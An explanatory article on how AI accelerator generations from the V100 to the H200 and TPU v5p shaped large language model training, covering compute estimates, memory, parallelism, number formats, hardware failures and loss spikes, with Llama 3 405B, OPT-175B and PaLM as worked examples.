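# AI chip generations, training stability and one training run's share of world AI compute

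## What a large training run asks of its hardware

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and a training run is the long computation that turns the network from random numbers into a working model. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of AI chips for weeks or months. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks; Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best known. Since 2020, each generation has changed how much memory a chip holds, how fast chips exchange data and how many can work as one machine. The world has also bought far more of them. One run's share of the world's AI compute therefore changes over time, whether one counts chips at a given moment (capacity share) or chip-hours over a year (annual share).

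Meta's Llama 3 405B is a good example because Meta published details that developers often keep private, chiefly in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The training run would have taken about 3,000 years on just one of the chips Meta used, running at the speed Meta achieved.

### One training step

Training text reaches the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a token averages just under four characters in English text. The model consists of 405 billion parameters, also called weights, which are adjustable numbers that the chips multiply with the input layer by layer.

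In the forward pass, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the software scores the predictions against the real text. This score is called the loss, and lower is better. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every parameter, which measures how much and in which direction the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. An optimiser, usually a variant of the Adam algorithm, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The two passes and this update make up one step. For most of its run, Llama 3 405B processed about 16 million tokens per step, which works out at about 1.1 million steps in all. Each step took about six seconds once the run had reached its full size.

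Large runs are normally synchronous. Each group of chips that holds a copy of the model computes gradients from its own slice of the batch (the tokens for that step), then averages them with every other group's before any group updates its parameters. This keeps the copies identical, but it means every chip has to finish a step before any chip can start the next one. A single slow chip can hold back thousands of others, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, and a broken one may force a restart of the whole job.

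After a failure, a training run resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state, and loses any work done since. *MoFa* (2025), which presents a method for predicting the performance of training runs, lists a checkpoint's contents as the parameters, the optimiser's state and the seeds of the random number generators. With hourly checkpoints, a failure at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average, or about 8,000 chip-hours on a cluster of 16,384 chips. More frequent checkpoints reduce this loss but can pause the chips more often. The state of Llama 3 405B is roughly 5 terabytes, and Meta's storage could sustain 2 terabytes per second, so in principle writing a checkpoint took only a few seconds. However, Meta reports that the writes come in bursts, which saturate the storage network for short periods.

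### Six operations per parameter per token

Two numbers are enough to estimate how much arithmetic a run involves. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the derivation. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two floating-point operations (FLOP). The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it has to produce gradients for the values passing between layers as well as for the parameters. Two plus four gives the rule:

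training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Llama 3 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to the reference page *Llama 3.1*. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the budget Meta reports.

The rule is approximate because it leaves out the part of attention (the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones) that takes more computation as the text gets longer. NVIDIA, in its benchmark documentation for the same model, counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the rule gives, presumably for this reason. A different adjustment is needed for mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual practice and counts only the active parameters,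 the ones a token passes through, although the idle experts still take up memory.

The rule doesn't set the number of tokens. The best-known guide, about 20 tokens per parameter, comes from 2022 work on the Chinchilla model, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects a model to be heavily used has reason to train a smaller one on more tokens, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Llama 3 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter. Qwen3-8B, a small model in *UberWeb*'s comparison, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter.

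The length of the run then follows from the hardware:

days = training compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

Peak speed is the number of operations per second on the chip's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the run turns into useful model arithmetic. *Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute, puts utilisation at 30–50% for large runs. Chips lose the rest waiting for memory and for each other. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the format Meta chose, and reached 41% utilisation in the main configuration. At that rate the run would take 66 days, and Meta's full range of 38–43% gives 63 to 71 days. The real run took longer because part of it used 8,192 chips and interruptions took up some of the time.

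An outsider can use the same formula in reverse to estimate the compute when a developer discloses its chips and training time but not its tokens. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because estimating from hardware usually means guessing the utilisation.

### Number formats and H100-equivalents

Peak speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits store each number and how those bits are split between range and precision. Epoch AI explains that more bits give more precision but take more storage and computing. FP32 uses 32 bits, BF16 and FP16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the peak speed. Lower precision also causes larger rounding errors, so it can affect the stability of training as well as its speed.

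The usual unit for comparing clusters of different chips is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million chips with 2.3 times the H100's speed equal 2.3 million H100e. Meta's 16,384 H100s count as 16,384 H100e, even though Meta trained in BF16 and did not use their 8-bit speed. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy. It is based on data sheets and does not account for memory or the links between chips, so two clusters with the same H100e can perform quite differently on a large run.

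### Why memory matters

In 16-bit form the 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes, which is more than ten H100s can hold at 80 gigabytes each. Training takes eight times that. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out the bytes per parameter for mixed-precision training, in which the chips do most of the arithmetic in 16 bits but keep a more exact copy in 32. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses their accounting:

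| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 |
| Exact copy of the parameters, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's running estimate of its variance, 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

The exact copy is there because each update is tiny. Added to a 16-bit number, many updates would vanish in the rounding.

At 16 bytes per parameter, 405 billion parameters need 6.5 terabytes, or at least 81 chips with 80 gigabytes each. In practice, NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* (2025), a ready-made recipe for training the model, requires at least 576 such chips to fit the full model. Much of the difference comes from activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces in the forward pass and that the chips must keep until the backward pass has used them. For a model of only 1.5 billion parameters,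 Rajbhandari and colleagues put the state at 24 gigabytes and the activations at about 60, with a batch of 32 sequences. Discarding most activations and recomputing them later cuts the 60 gigabytes to about 8 but adds a third more computation. Memory also fragments, and in extreme cases they saw runs fail for lack of space with over 30% of memory still free.

In the simplest arrangement, every chip stores all sixteen bytes for each parameter, and a chip with 32 gigabytes runs out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed sharding, which Meta later adapted, so that each chip stores only a slice of the state. Slicing the optimiser's state and the gradients cuts memory use by up to a factor of eight without adding traffic between chips. Slicing the parameters too makes the saving proportional to the number of chips, but the chips must then fetch parameters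 from one another whenever they use them. This raises traffic by half and so increases the need for faster links.

### Why links matter

A small group of chips, called a scale-up domain, shares very fast links and can work almost as one chip. In Meta's cluster, each domain was a server with eight chips, and a slower scale-out network connected the servers. An H100 can do about 20,000 operations in the time that network took to carry one byte to or from it. If a way of dividing the work does fewer operations than that per byte sent over the scale-out network, it leaves chips idle. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes using this ratio to decide how to divide the model.

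Engineers have four main ways to divide the work, and large runs combine them.

| Kind of parallelism | What it divides | What the chips send | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch | Gradients and updated parameters | Once per step |
| Tensor | The matrices inside each layer | Activations and their gradients | Several times per layer |
| Pipeline | The stack of layers | Activations and gradients at the boundary between two stages | For each small batch at each boundary |
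| Expert | The experts in a mixture-of-experts layer | Each token's activations, to its experts and back | In every such layer |

Meta's cluster had 16,384 chips, but a batch of 16 million tokens contained only 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Data parallelism alone could not have used the whole cluster, because there was only one sequence for every eight chips. A larger batch would have given every chip its own sequence, but past a certain size larger batches slow down learning. Meta therefore split every layer across eight chips (tensor parallelism) and the stack of layers across sixteen groups of eight (pipeline parallelism). Each copy of the model covered 128 chips, and 128 copies ran at the same time.

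In this layout, each chip holds about 3.2 billion parameters. Once per step it sends their gradients in 32 bits and collects updated parameters in 16, roughly 19 gigabytes in all, which takes the scale-out network about 0.4 seconds of a six-second step. Much of that can overlap with computation. For tensor parallelism, however, Chu and colleagues count four exchanges in every layer, and the chips can do nothing useful until each one finishes. If the backward pass repeats the four exchanges of the forward pass, every chip sends around 240 gigabytes per step. Over the scale-out network, that would add nearly five seconds to the six-second step. Rajbhandari and colleagues had run into the same problem when they split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers this way and got less than 5% of the chips' peak speed.

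Tensor parallelism belongs inside the scale-up domain, whose size limits how finely engineers can split a layer. Pipeline parallelism can use the slower network because only neighbouring stages exchange data. However, later stages stand idle until the first small batches reach them, and early stages stand idle at the end while the later ones finish. The ratio of idle to working time is (stages − 1) ÷ (small batches × pieces per chip). With sixteen stages, sixteen small batches and one piece per chip, the chips would idle almost as long as they worked. Giving each chip eight separate pieces of the model cuts the ratio to about 12%, but requires more messages between chips.

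In a mixture-of-experts model, which Llama 3 405B is not, tokens must travel to the chips that hold their experts and return before the next layer can start. This traffic can cross the scale-out network, but it recurs in every mixture layer and is hard to overlap with computation, so a larger scale-up domain helps here too. For very long texts, Meta also used context parallelism, which splits the sequence across chips and exchanges part of the attention data once per layer.

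### Two meanings of stability

Engineers use "stability" to mean either that the run keeps going, with chips, cables and software working and quick restarts after failures, or that the model keeps learning, with the loss continuing to fall. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss, and a run diverges if the model does not recover from it. Llama 3 405B's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, but Meta reports few loss spikes and no need to intervene to correct divergence.

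After a hardware fault, the operators swap the machine and reload the checkpoint, losing only time. Reloading after a divergence may just replay the same failure, so someone has to change the data, the learning rate or the arithmetic. A few hardware faults also affect the training calculations. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip produces a wrong result without raising an error, so the run continues while bad numbers enter the model.

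Splitting a model over thousands of chips can disturb its training. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total, and every kind of parallelism changes that order. Chu and colleagues could not tell at first whether an odd loss curve came from rounding or from a bug. To find out, they made an undivided version of the computation add in the same order as the divided one and checked that the results matched to the last bit. Where rounding was the cause, they summed the gradients in 32-bit precision.

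Training on more tokens exposes a run to more trouble of both kinds. For a given model, chip-hours grow in proportion to tokens, and the expected number of hardware faults is the number of chip-hours times the failure rate per chip-hour. Doubling the number of chips halves the length of the run but leaves the expected number of faults about the same, so faults arrive twice as often, and each one stops twice as many chips.

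For learning, the number of steps matters more, because each step starts with any errors left by earlier ones. Batches cannot grow without limit, so a run over 15 trillion tokens needs roughly a million steps. If each step carried a one-in-a-million chance of a ruinous spike, a run of 1.1 million steps would have about a two-in-three chance of hitting at least one. The real risk surely varies over the run. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens because smaller batches made early training more stable.

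## The V100, A100 and TPU v4 generations, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model it announced in 2020, on Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. Also in 2020, Nvidia released the A100, the V100's successor, and Google began running TPU v4, the successor to TPU v3. The figures below for Nvidia's chips are for the versions with Nvidia's fast links and come from the company's data sheets, NVIDIA (2019) and NVIDIA (2021). The figures for Google's chips come from Google Cloud's *TPU v3* and *TPU v4* pages, except the link speeds, which come from the 2023 paper *TPU v4* by Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, the chip's designers.

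| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Link bandwidth per chip, both directions | Scale-up domain | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16 or 32 GB | 900 GB/s | 125 | 300 GB/s | 8 chips (16 in some servers) | 300 W maximum |
| A100 40 GB | 40 GB | 1,555 GB/s | 312 | 600 GB/s | 8 chips (16 in some servers) | 400 W maximum |
| A100 80 GB | 80 GB | 2,039 GB/s | 312 | 600 GB/s | 8 chips (16 in some servers) | 400 W maximum |
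| TPU v3 | 32 GiB (34 GB) | 900 GB/s | 123 | 560 GB/s | 1,024 chips | 220 W measured mean |
| TPU v4 | 32 GiB (34 GB) | 1,200 GB/s | 275 | 600 GB/s | 4,096 chips | 170 W measured mean |

Nvidia and Google report link bandwidth and power differently. Nvidia adds up the traffic in both directions, while Jouppi and colleagues count one direction, so the table doubles their bandwidth figures. For power, Nvidia states the most a chip may draw, while Google states the average it measured in use. Jouppi and Swing (2023) put TPU v4's typical draw at about 200 watts and explain that Google designed for a higher limit so that the chips would never have to slow down. When Jouppi and colleagues ran the same benchmarks on 64 chips of each kind, the A100s drew 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power as the TPUs, a smaller gap than the table suggests.

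The 80 GB A100 had 2.5 times the memory and arithmetic speed of the 32 GB V100 and 2.3 times the memory bandwidth, but only twice the bandwidth between chips. To stay busy, an A100 therefore had to do about a quarter more arithmetic than a V100 for each byte it exchanged with other chips.

Peak speed is a poor guide to which of these chips trains faster. The A100's peak is 13% higher than the TPU v4's, but about 4,100 TPU v4 chips trained models faster than a similar number of A100s in MLPerf, an industry benchmark competition. They were 1.15 times as fast on the language model BERT and 1.67 times as fast on the image classifier ResNet. Google's engineers made this comparison, but they used published results.

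### Nvidia's server and Google's pod

Nvidia built its scale-up domain inside one server. Eight A100s connect through NVLink, Nvidia's own fast link, and switch chips called NVSwitch, which let any two A100s exchange data at full speed. NVIDIA (2020) advertised the eight chips as a single gigantic GPU, with links almost ten times as fast as the standard connection inside a computer.

Data moves much more slowly between servers than within one. Servers of that period typically had one InfiniBand network adapter per GPU, which carried 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second each way, while NVLink carried 300 gigabytes per second each way between GPUs in the same server. An A100 can do about 12,500 operations in the time the network takes to carry one byte. A model the size of GPT-3 had to be trained over that network because its training state, at 16 bytes per parameter, takes up 2.8 terabytes.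 Storing it requires the GPU memory of eleven V100 servers or five A100 servers, before counting activations.

Google made the scale-up domain much larger and gave each chip fewer direct connections. A TPU v4 chip has six links, one to each neighbour in a three-dimensional grid, and data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between. The last chip in each row also connects to the first, making the grid a torus. TPU v3 used a two-dimensional torus. With the same number of chips, the third dimension shortens the routes and adds links between the two halves of the machine, so data can move between them two to four times as fast.

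A TPU v4 machine is built from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. Each cube occupies one rack, and electrical cables connect the chips inside it. Sixteen optical fibres leave each of the cube's six faces, 96 in all, and run to 48 optical switches. Inside each switch, movable mirrors reflect the light from one fibre into another. With 64 cubes, the machine has 4,096 chips. Operators can change which cubes are directly connected in a few milliseconds by tilting the mirrors, without recabling.

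Google chose this design mainly for reliability. Each group of four chips depends on a host computer, so a full pod has 1,024 hosts. If each host works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all 1,024 work at once only 36% of the time. At 99% per host, the chance is about one in 30,000. A cube has only 16 hosts, and at 99% per host, all 16 work about 85% of the time. On average, that leaves 54 of the 64 cubes healthy. The switches can join any 48 of those, adjacent or not, into a machine of 3,072 chips. According to Jouppi and colleagues, a pod with fixed wiring would need hosts that work 99.9% of the time to offer reasonable throughput on large jobs.

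TPU v4 keeps its mirrors in one fixed arrangement for each job, so a failure still sends the run back to its last checkpoint. Operators can then restart it with a healthy cube in place of the broken one instead of waiting for a repair. The optical equipment accounts for less than 5% of the machine's cost and less than 3% of its power.

The choice of network mattered less for speed. Google simulated a version with eight-chip groups joined by InfiniBand and found that averaging gradients took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long. Because communication is only part of a training step, Jouppi and colleagues estimate that the whole run might slow by as little as 10%. Adjusting the shape of the chip grid helped more in some cases. For GPT-3's training computation on 512 chips, an automated search over grid shapes and ways to divide the model found a setup 1.2 times as fast as an expert's design.

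### From FP16 to BF16

The V100 and A100 both compute in FP16, the older 16-bit format. TPUs use BF16, which Google developed for neural networks. The A100 added support for BF16 and runs it at the same speed as FP16. Both formats use one bit for the sign and divide the rest between exponent bits, which set how large or small a number can be, and mantissa bits, which set how precisely it can be represented.

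| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | Smallest number at full precision | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.0000001 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.001 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 0.008 |

FP16 can represent values somewhat below its smallest full-precision number by giving up mantissa bits, but it rounds anything much smaller than 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) to zero. Gradients are often that small. In *Mixed Precision Training*, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) found that about 5% of the weight gradients in a speech recognition model fell below this limit. One of their object detectors diverged when they trained it in FP16 without correction.

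The remedy was loss scaling. Every gradient is proportional to the loss, so multiplying the loss by a constant before the backward pass multiplies all the gradients by the same constant and lifts the small ones into FP16's range. The software divides the gradients by the constant before it updates the parameters. For the object detector, a factor of 8 was enough to match the accuracy of 32-bit training, so training had failed for lack of the gradients between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴. Other networks need much larger factors. In a worked example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 36% of the first layer's gradients are still zero at a factor of 65,536, and the last one becomes nonzero only at 2²⁸, about 270 million.

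If the factor is too large, a gradient can exceed 65,504 and overflow to infinity, and one update with an infinite gradient ruins the parameters. Training software therefore adjusts the factor during training, a method called dynamic loss scaling. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes the usual rule, in which the software raises the factor after a number of steps without an overflow and lowers it immediately after any overflow. The software can also skip the update whose gradients overflowed.

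BF16 has the same eight exponent bits as FP32, so a gradient that fits in FP32's range also fits in BF16's, and loss scaling becomes unnecessary. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, tested the format at Intel and Facebook by running ordinary 32-bit software and rounding away the lower 16 bits of each number. Networks for image recognition, speech, translation and recommendation were about as accurate as with FP32, in the same number of steps and with the same settings. A German-to-English translation network, for example, scored 29.3 on the standard measure in both formats. These networks were tiny compared with GPT-3, and the study could not show how the format would behave over a much longer run.

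BF16 is less precise than FP16. Its steps are eight times as coarse, so more of the optimiser's small updates are lost to rounding. Narang and colleagues calculated that an FP16 parameter can lose an update once the parameter is 2,048 times larger than the update. BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits, so the same reasoning gives a threshold of 256, and training in BF16 still needs the 32-bit copy of the parameters. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* argues for going back to FP16, partly because the standard frameworks now handle loss scaling with a single setting.

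### Two runs that kept breaking

Meta trained OPT-175B to try to match GPT-3 and let researchers study the result, and it released the engineers' logbook with the model. The run used 992 A100s with 80 GB of memory each, kept the parameters in FP16 and the optimiser's state in FP32, and relied on dynamic loss scaling (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, *OPT*, 2022).

Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Each time, the engineers paused the run to test the machines and remove any they suspected were faulty. They removed more than 100 hosts in total, and they estimate from this number that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times. Training on the scheduled 300 billion tokens would take about 25 days at the best speed they report, 147 trillion operations per second per chip, or a third longer if that speed includes activations computed twice. The run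 therefore took about twice as long as the computation alone required.

*Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports more than 40 interruptions over two weeks in Meta's records, from hardware, infrastructure and other external causes. *BLOOM* (2022), the report on an open 176-billion-parameter model, mentions one or two GPU failures a week on 384 GPUs. Per thousand chips, that is roughly three to five failures a week, compared with about twelve hardware restarts a week for Meta's OPT-175B. The two teams counted different events, so the difference is only a rough sign that Meta's cluster was less reliable.

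OPT-175B's loss also diverged repeatedly during training. When this happened, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and the run recovered. They did this so often that the learning rate followed a jagged path instead of the smooth decline they had planned. Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its overall size exceeds a cap, and early in the run the engineers lowered that cap from 1.0 to 0.3. They also tried a simpler optimiser, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back. Resetting the loss-scaling factor fixed only some divergences.

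Zhang and colleagues noticed that when training diverged, the activations in the last layer grew suddenly and the loss-scaling factor fell sharply towards zero. The factor is meant to enlarge the gradients, so a value below 1 means that the software is shrinking them to make them fit. The low factor looks more like a symptom of exploding gradients than their cause, which would explain why resetting it helped only sometimes. The engineers chose to restart from a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink.

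Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on 6,144 TPU v4 chips in two pods. Jouppi and colleagues report that the training run sustained 57.8% of the chips' peak speed over 50 days. That figure includes repeated arithmetic, so it is not comparable with the 41% for Llama 3 405B. The PaLM team put utilisation at 46.2%, excluding repeated arithmetic.

*PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 20 loss spikes, at irregular intervals and sometimes late in the run, despite gradient clipping. The team restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, which covered the data the model had read just before and during the spike. The loss did not spike again at that point. Restarting without skipping those batches would have reproduced the spike, because the PaLM software was deterministic.

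To test whether something in the skipped text alone caused the spikes, the team took the batches from around a spike and trained the model on them from a different, earlier checkpoint. No spike appeared. They concluded that a spike required a combination of particular batches and a particular state of the parameters.

### Why token counts rose

All these models were trained on little text for their size. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens amount to fewer than two per parameter, and developers who wanted a better model mainly built a larger one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper behind the rule of six operations per parameter per token, had given them a reason by concluding that most of any extra compute should go into parameters. Under its formula, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens.

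Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, overturned this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed the compute and varied the size of the model. Models that were too small could not make use of all the text, and models that were too large used up the budget before they had read enough of it, so the loss traced a valley with the best size at the bottom. Repeating this for larger budgets showed how the best size moves. They also fitted a formula to all the runs:

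loss ≈ E + A ÷ parametersᵃ + B ÷ tokensᵇ

E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too few tokens. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, a developer with a fixed compute budget can reduce one term only by increasing the other. The fitted exponents a and b are similar, so it is best to increase parameters and tokens at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the best choice is a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

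Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule. Developers normally lower the learning rate over a run, and a model reaches its best loss only if that decline ends when the training data does. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for all runs. Losses measured partway through a run were therefore worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have achieved, which distorted the comparison between model size and data.

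To check the result at full scale, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly all the tests. The last column uses the rule of six operations.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
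|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

The finding changed at least one run that was already under way. *BLOOM* reports training its large models on another 25 billion tokens in response, which had to be repeated text. For other developers, the finding meant training smaller models on more tokens. At OPT-175B's batch size of 2 million tokens, 300 billion tokens take 150,000 steps and 1.4 trillion take 700,000, so a run had several times as many chances to go wrong.

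### What engineers believed about spikes

In 2022 nobody had an accepted explanation for loss spikes, and the main suspects were the data, the number format and the learning rate.

Meta dropped several parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, partly because they tended to cause jumps in the gradients of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. This is consistent with PaLM's replay test, since some text may well make spikes more likely even if no batch causes one from every checkpoint.

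Some of the evidence against FP16 came from the BLOOM project, whose earlier 104-billion-parameter model had diverged irrecoverably on V100s. The team suspected that FP16's narrow range was the cause and trained the final model in BF16 on A100s. But PaLM's training loss spiked on TPUs, whose 16-bit format is BF16, so a narrow range cannot have been the only cause of instability.

Lowering the learning rate stabilised OPT-175B's training several times, which suggests that the updates had been too large for the state the model was in. It doesn't explain how the model got into that state or why the last layer's activations grew first. The BLOOM team had adjusted the optimiser's averaging, the gradient clipping and weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) on a model with 104 billion parameters, but this had not helped.

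All of these ideas were hard to test because the models were so large. PaLM's smaller versions, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, had no such spikes, so a small experiment could run smoothly and still reveal little about the large run. Repeating the large run to test a theory was far too expensive, and researchers learned only later how to provoke similar instabilities in small models.

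## The Hopper generation and fifteen trillion tokens, 2022 to 2024

Hopper is Nvidia's name for the chip design behind the H100, announced in 2022, and the H200, which followed in late 2023. Google's TPU v5p came out at about the same time as the H200. The H100 figures below come from Nvidia's product page, and the TPU v5p figures come from Google Cloud's specifications. The H200 figures come from Nvidia's data sheet (NVIDIA, 2023), except the link figures, which come from *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

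| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Link bandwidth per chip, both directions | Scale-up domain | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 989 | 900 GB/s | 8 chips | 700 W maximum |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 989 | 900 GB/s | 8 chips | 700 W maximum |
| TPU v5p | 95 GiB (102 GB) | 2,765 GB/s | 459 | 1,200 GB/s | 8,960 chips (6,144 for one job) | – |

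Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 and H200, twice the figure in the table. Reaching that speed requires sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. Nvidia states in a footnote to the H100 data sheet that the speed without sparsity is half as high. Training runs rarely use sparsity, so the table has the lower figure.

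The H100's largest gain over the 80 GB A100 was in arithmetic speed. It has 3.2 times the 16-bit speed, but only 1.6 times the memory bandwidth, 1.5 times the link bandwidth and the same amount of memory. It can also draw 75% more power. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, according to NVIDIA, with 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth.

Google, by contrast, increased memory more than speed. TPU v5p has 1.7 times the 16-bit speed of TPU v4, 2.3 times the memory bandwidth and three times the memory. Google Cloud's *Enabling next-generation AI workloads* (2023) claims more than twice the arithmetic speed, which the 16-bit specifications do not support. It also reports, based on Google's internal data, that each TPU v5p chip trains a GPT-3-sized model 2.8 times as fast as a TPU v4 chip. Peak 16-bit speed explains only part of that gain, and the rest must come from memory,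 links between chips, software or the number format.

### The memory wall

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have arrived from its memory. When arithmetic speed grows faster than memory bandwidth, more of the work has to wait for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Dividing peak speed by memory bandwidth gives the number of operations a chip must do per byte to run at peak speed.

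For example, multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ operations. In a 16-bit format, reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6n² bytes, assuming that each number crosses the memory connection only once. The chip therefore does n ÷ 3 operations per byte moved, so only large matrices keep it busy.

| Chip | Operations per byte at peak speed | Smallest square matrix that keeps the chip busy |
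|---|---|---|
| A100 80 GB | 153 | about 460 × 460 |
| H100 | 295 | about 890 × 890 |
| H200 | 206 | about 620 × 620 |
| TPU v4 | 229 | about 690 × 690 |
| TPU v5p | 166 | about 500 × 500 |

The main matrices of a large language model are much bigger than this. Even after Meta split Llama 3 405B's layers across eight chips, one of the largest multiplications in each layer did about 3,000 operations per byte for a single sequence of 8,192 tokens. That is ten times what an H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy.

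The memory wall affects the smaller steps between these multiplications. *MoFa* counts one operation for each two-byte value in a normalisation layer, which rescales the activations, so the layer does at most half an operation per byte. The optimiser's update also reads and writes many bytes for a few operations. On such steps the H100 is only about 1.6 times as fast as the A100. If these steps took 10% of the time on an A100, they would take 18% on an H100, and the whole run would be 2.9 times as fast instead of 3.2.

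Limited memory bandwidth slows text generation more than training. A model that writes for one user at a time does only two operations with each two-byte parameter it fetches, or one operation per byte. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the H200's extra memory and bandwidth most valuable for serving long texts. In training, the main benefit is that a model fits on fewer chips. Excluding activations, the training state of Llama 3 405B fills 81 H100s but would fit on 46 H200s. An H200 nonetheless counts as one H100-equivalent.

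### Why Meta chose fifteen trillion tokens

Meta had trained Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens. To choose the successor's size, the company repeated DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments on its own data, with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. Extrapolating the results to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP gave an optimal size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. That is 41 tokens per parameter, about twice Chinchilla's ratio.

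By Meta's estimate, Llama 3 405B's 39 tokens per parameter were close to the best use of its training budget, even without considering the cost of running the model later. The estimate extended a trend to a budget 3,800 times that of the largest experiment, so it could have been well off. However, the loss changed less around the best model size as budgets grew, so a moderate error in size would have raised the loss only slightly.

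Meta also chose an ordinary model over a mixture of experts because it expected training to be more stable.

### The network and the layout

Meta's cluster had about 24,000 H100s, and training Llama 3 405B used up to 16,384 of them. Each rack held two servers, with eight chips each, connected by one switch, and 192 racks formed a pod of 3,072 chips. Within a pod, every chip could send data at its full network speed of 400 gigabits per second. The network between the eight pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for all chips to send at full speed at once.

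A job on 16,384 chips needed at least six pods, so some of its traffic had to cross the slower layer. Meta arranged the model so that this was mostly data-parallel traffic, which the chips can exchange while they calculate.

Training also produces a few very large streams of data. An ordinary switch usually sends a whole stream along one route, so two large streams can crowd onto one cable while another is idle. Meta divided the traffic between each pair of chips into 16 streams and changed how the switches assigned routes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, after tuning, this Ethernet network performed as well as the InfiniBand cluster on which Meta trained the smaller models.

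The layout also changed the number of layers in the model. Meta had planned 128 for Llama 3 405B, but Chu and colleagues removed one from the first pipeline stage and one from the last to balance the load, which left 126. The first stage stores the most intermediate results, and the last does the extra work of computing the output and the loss.

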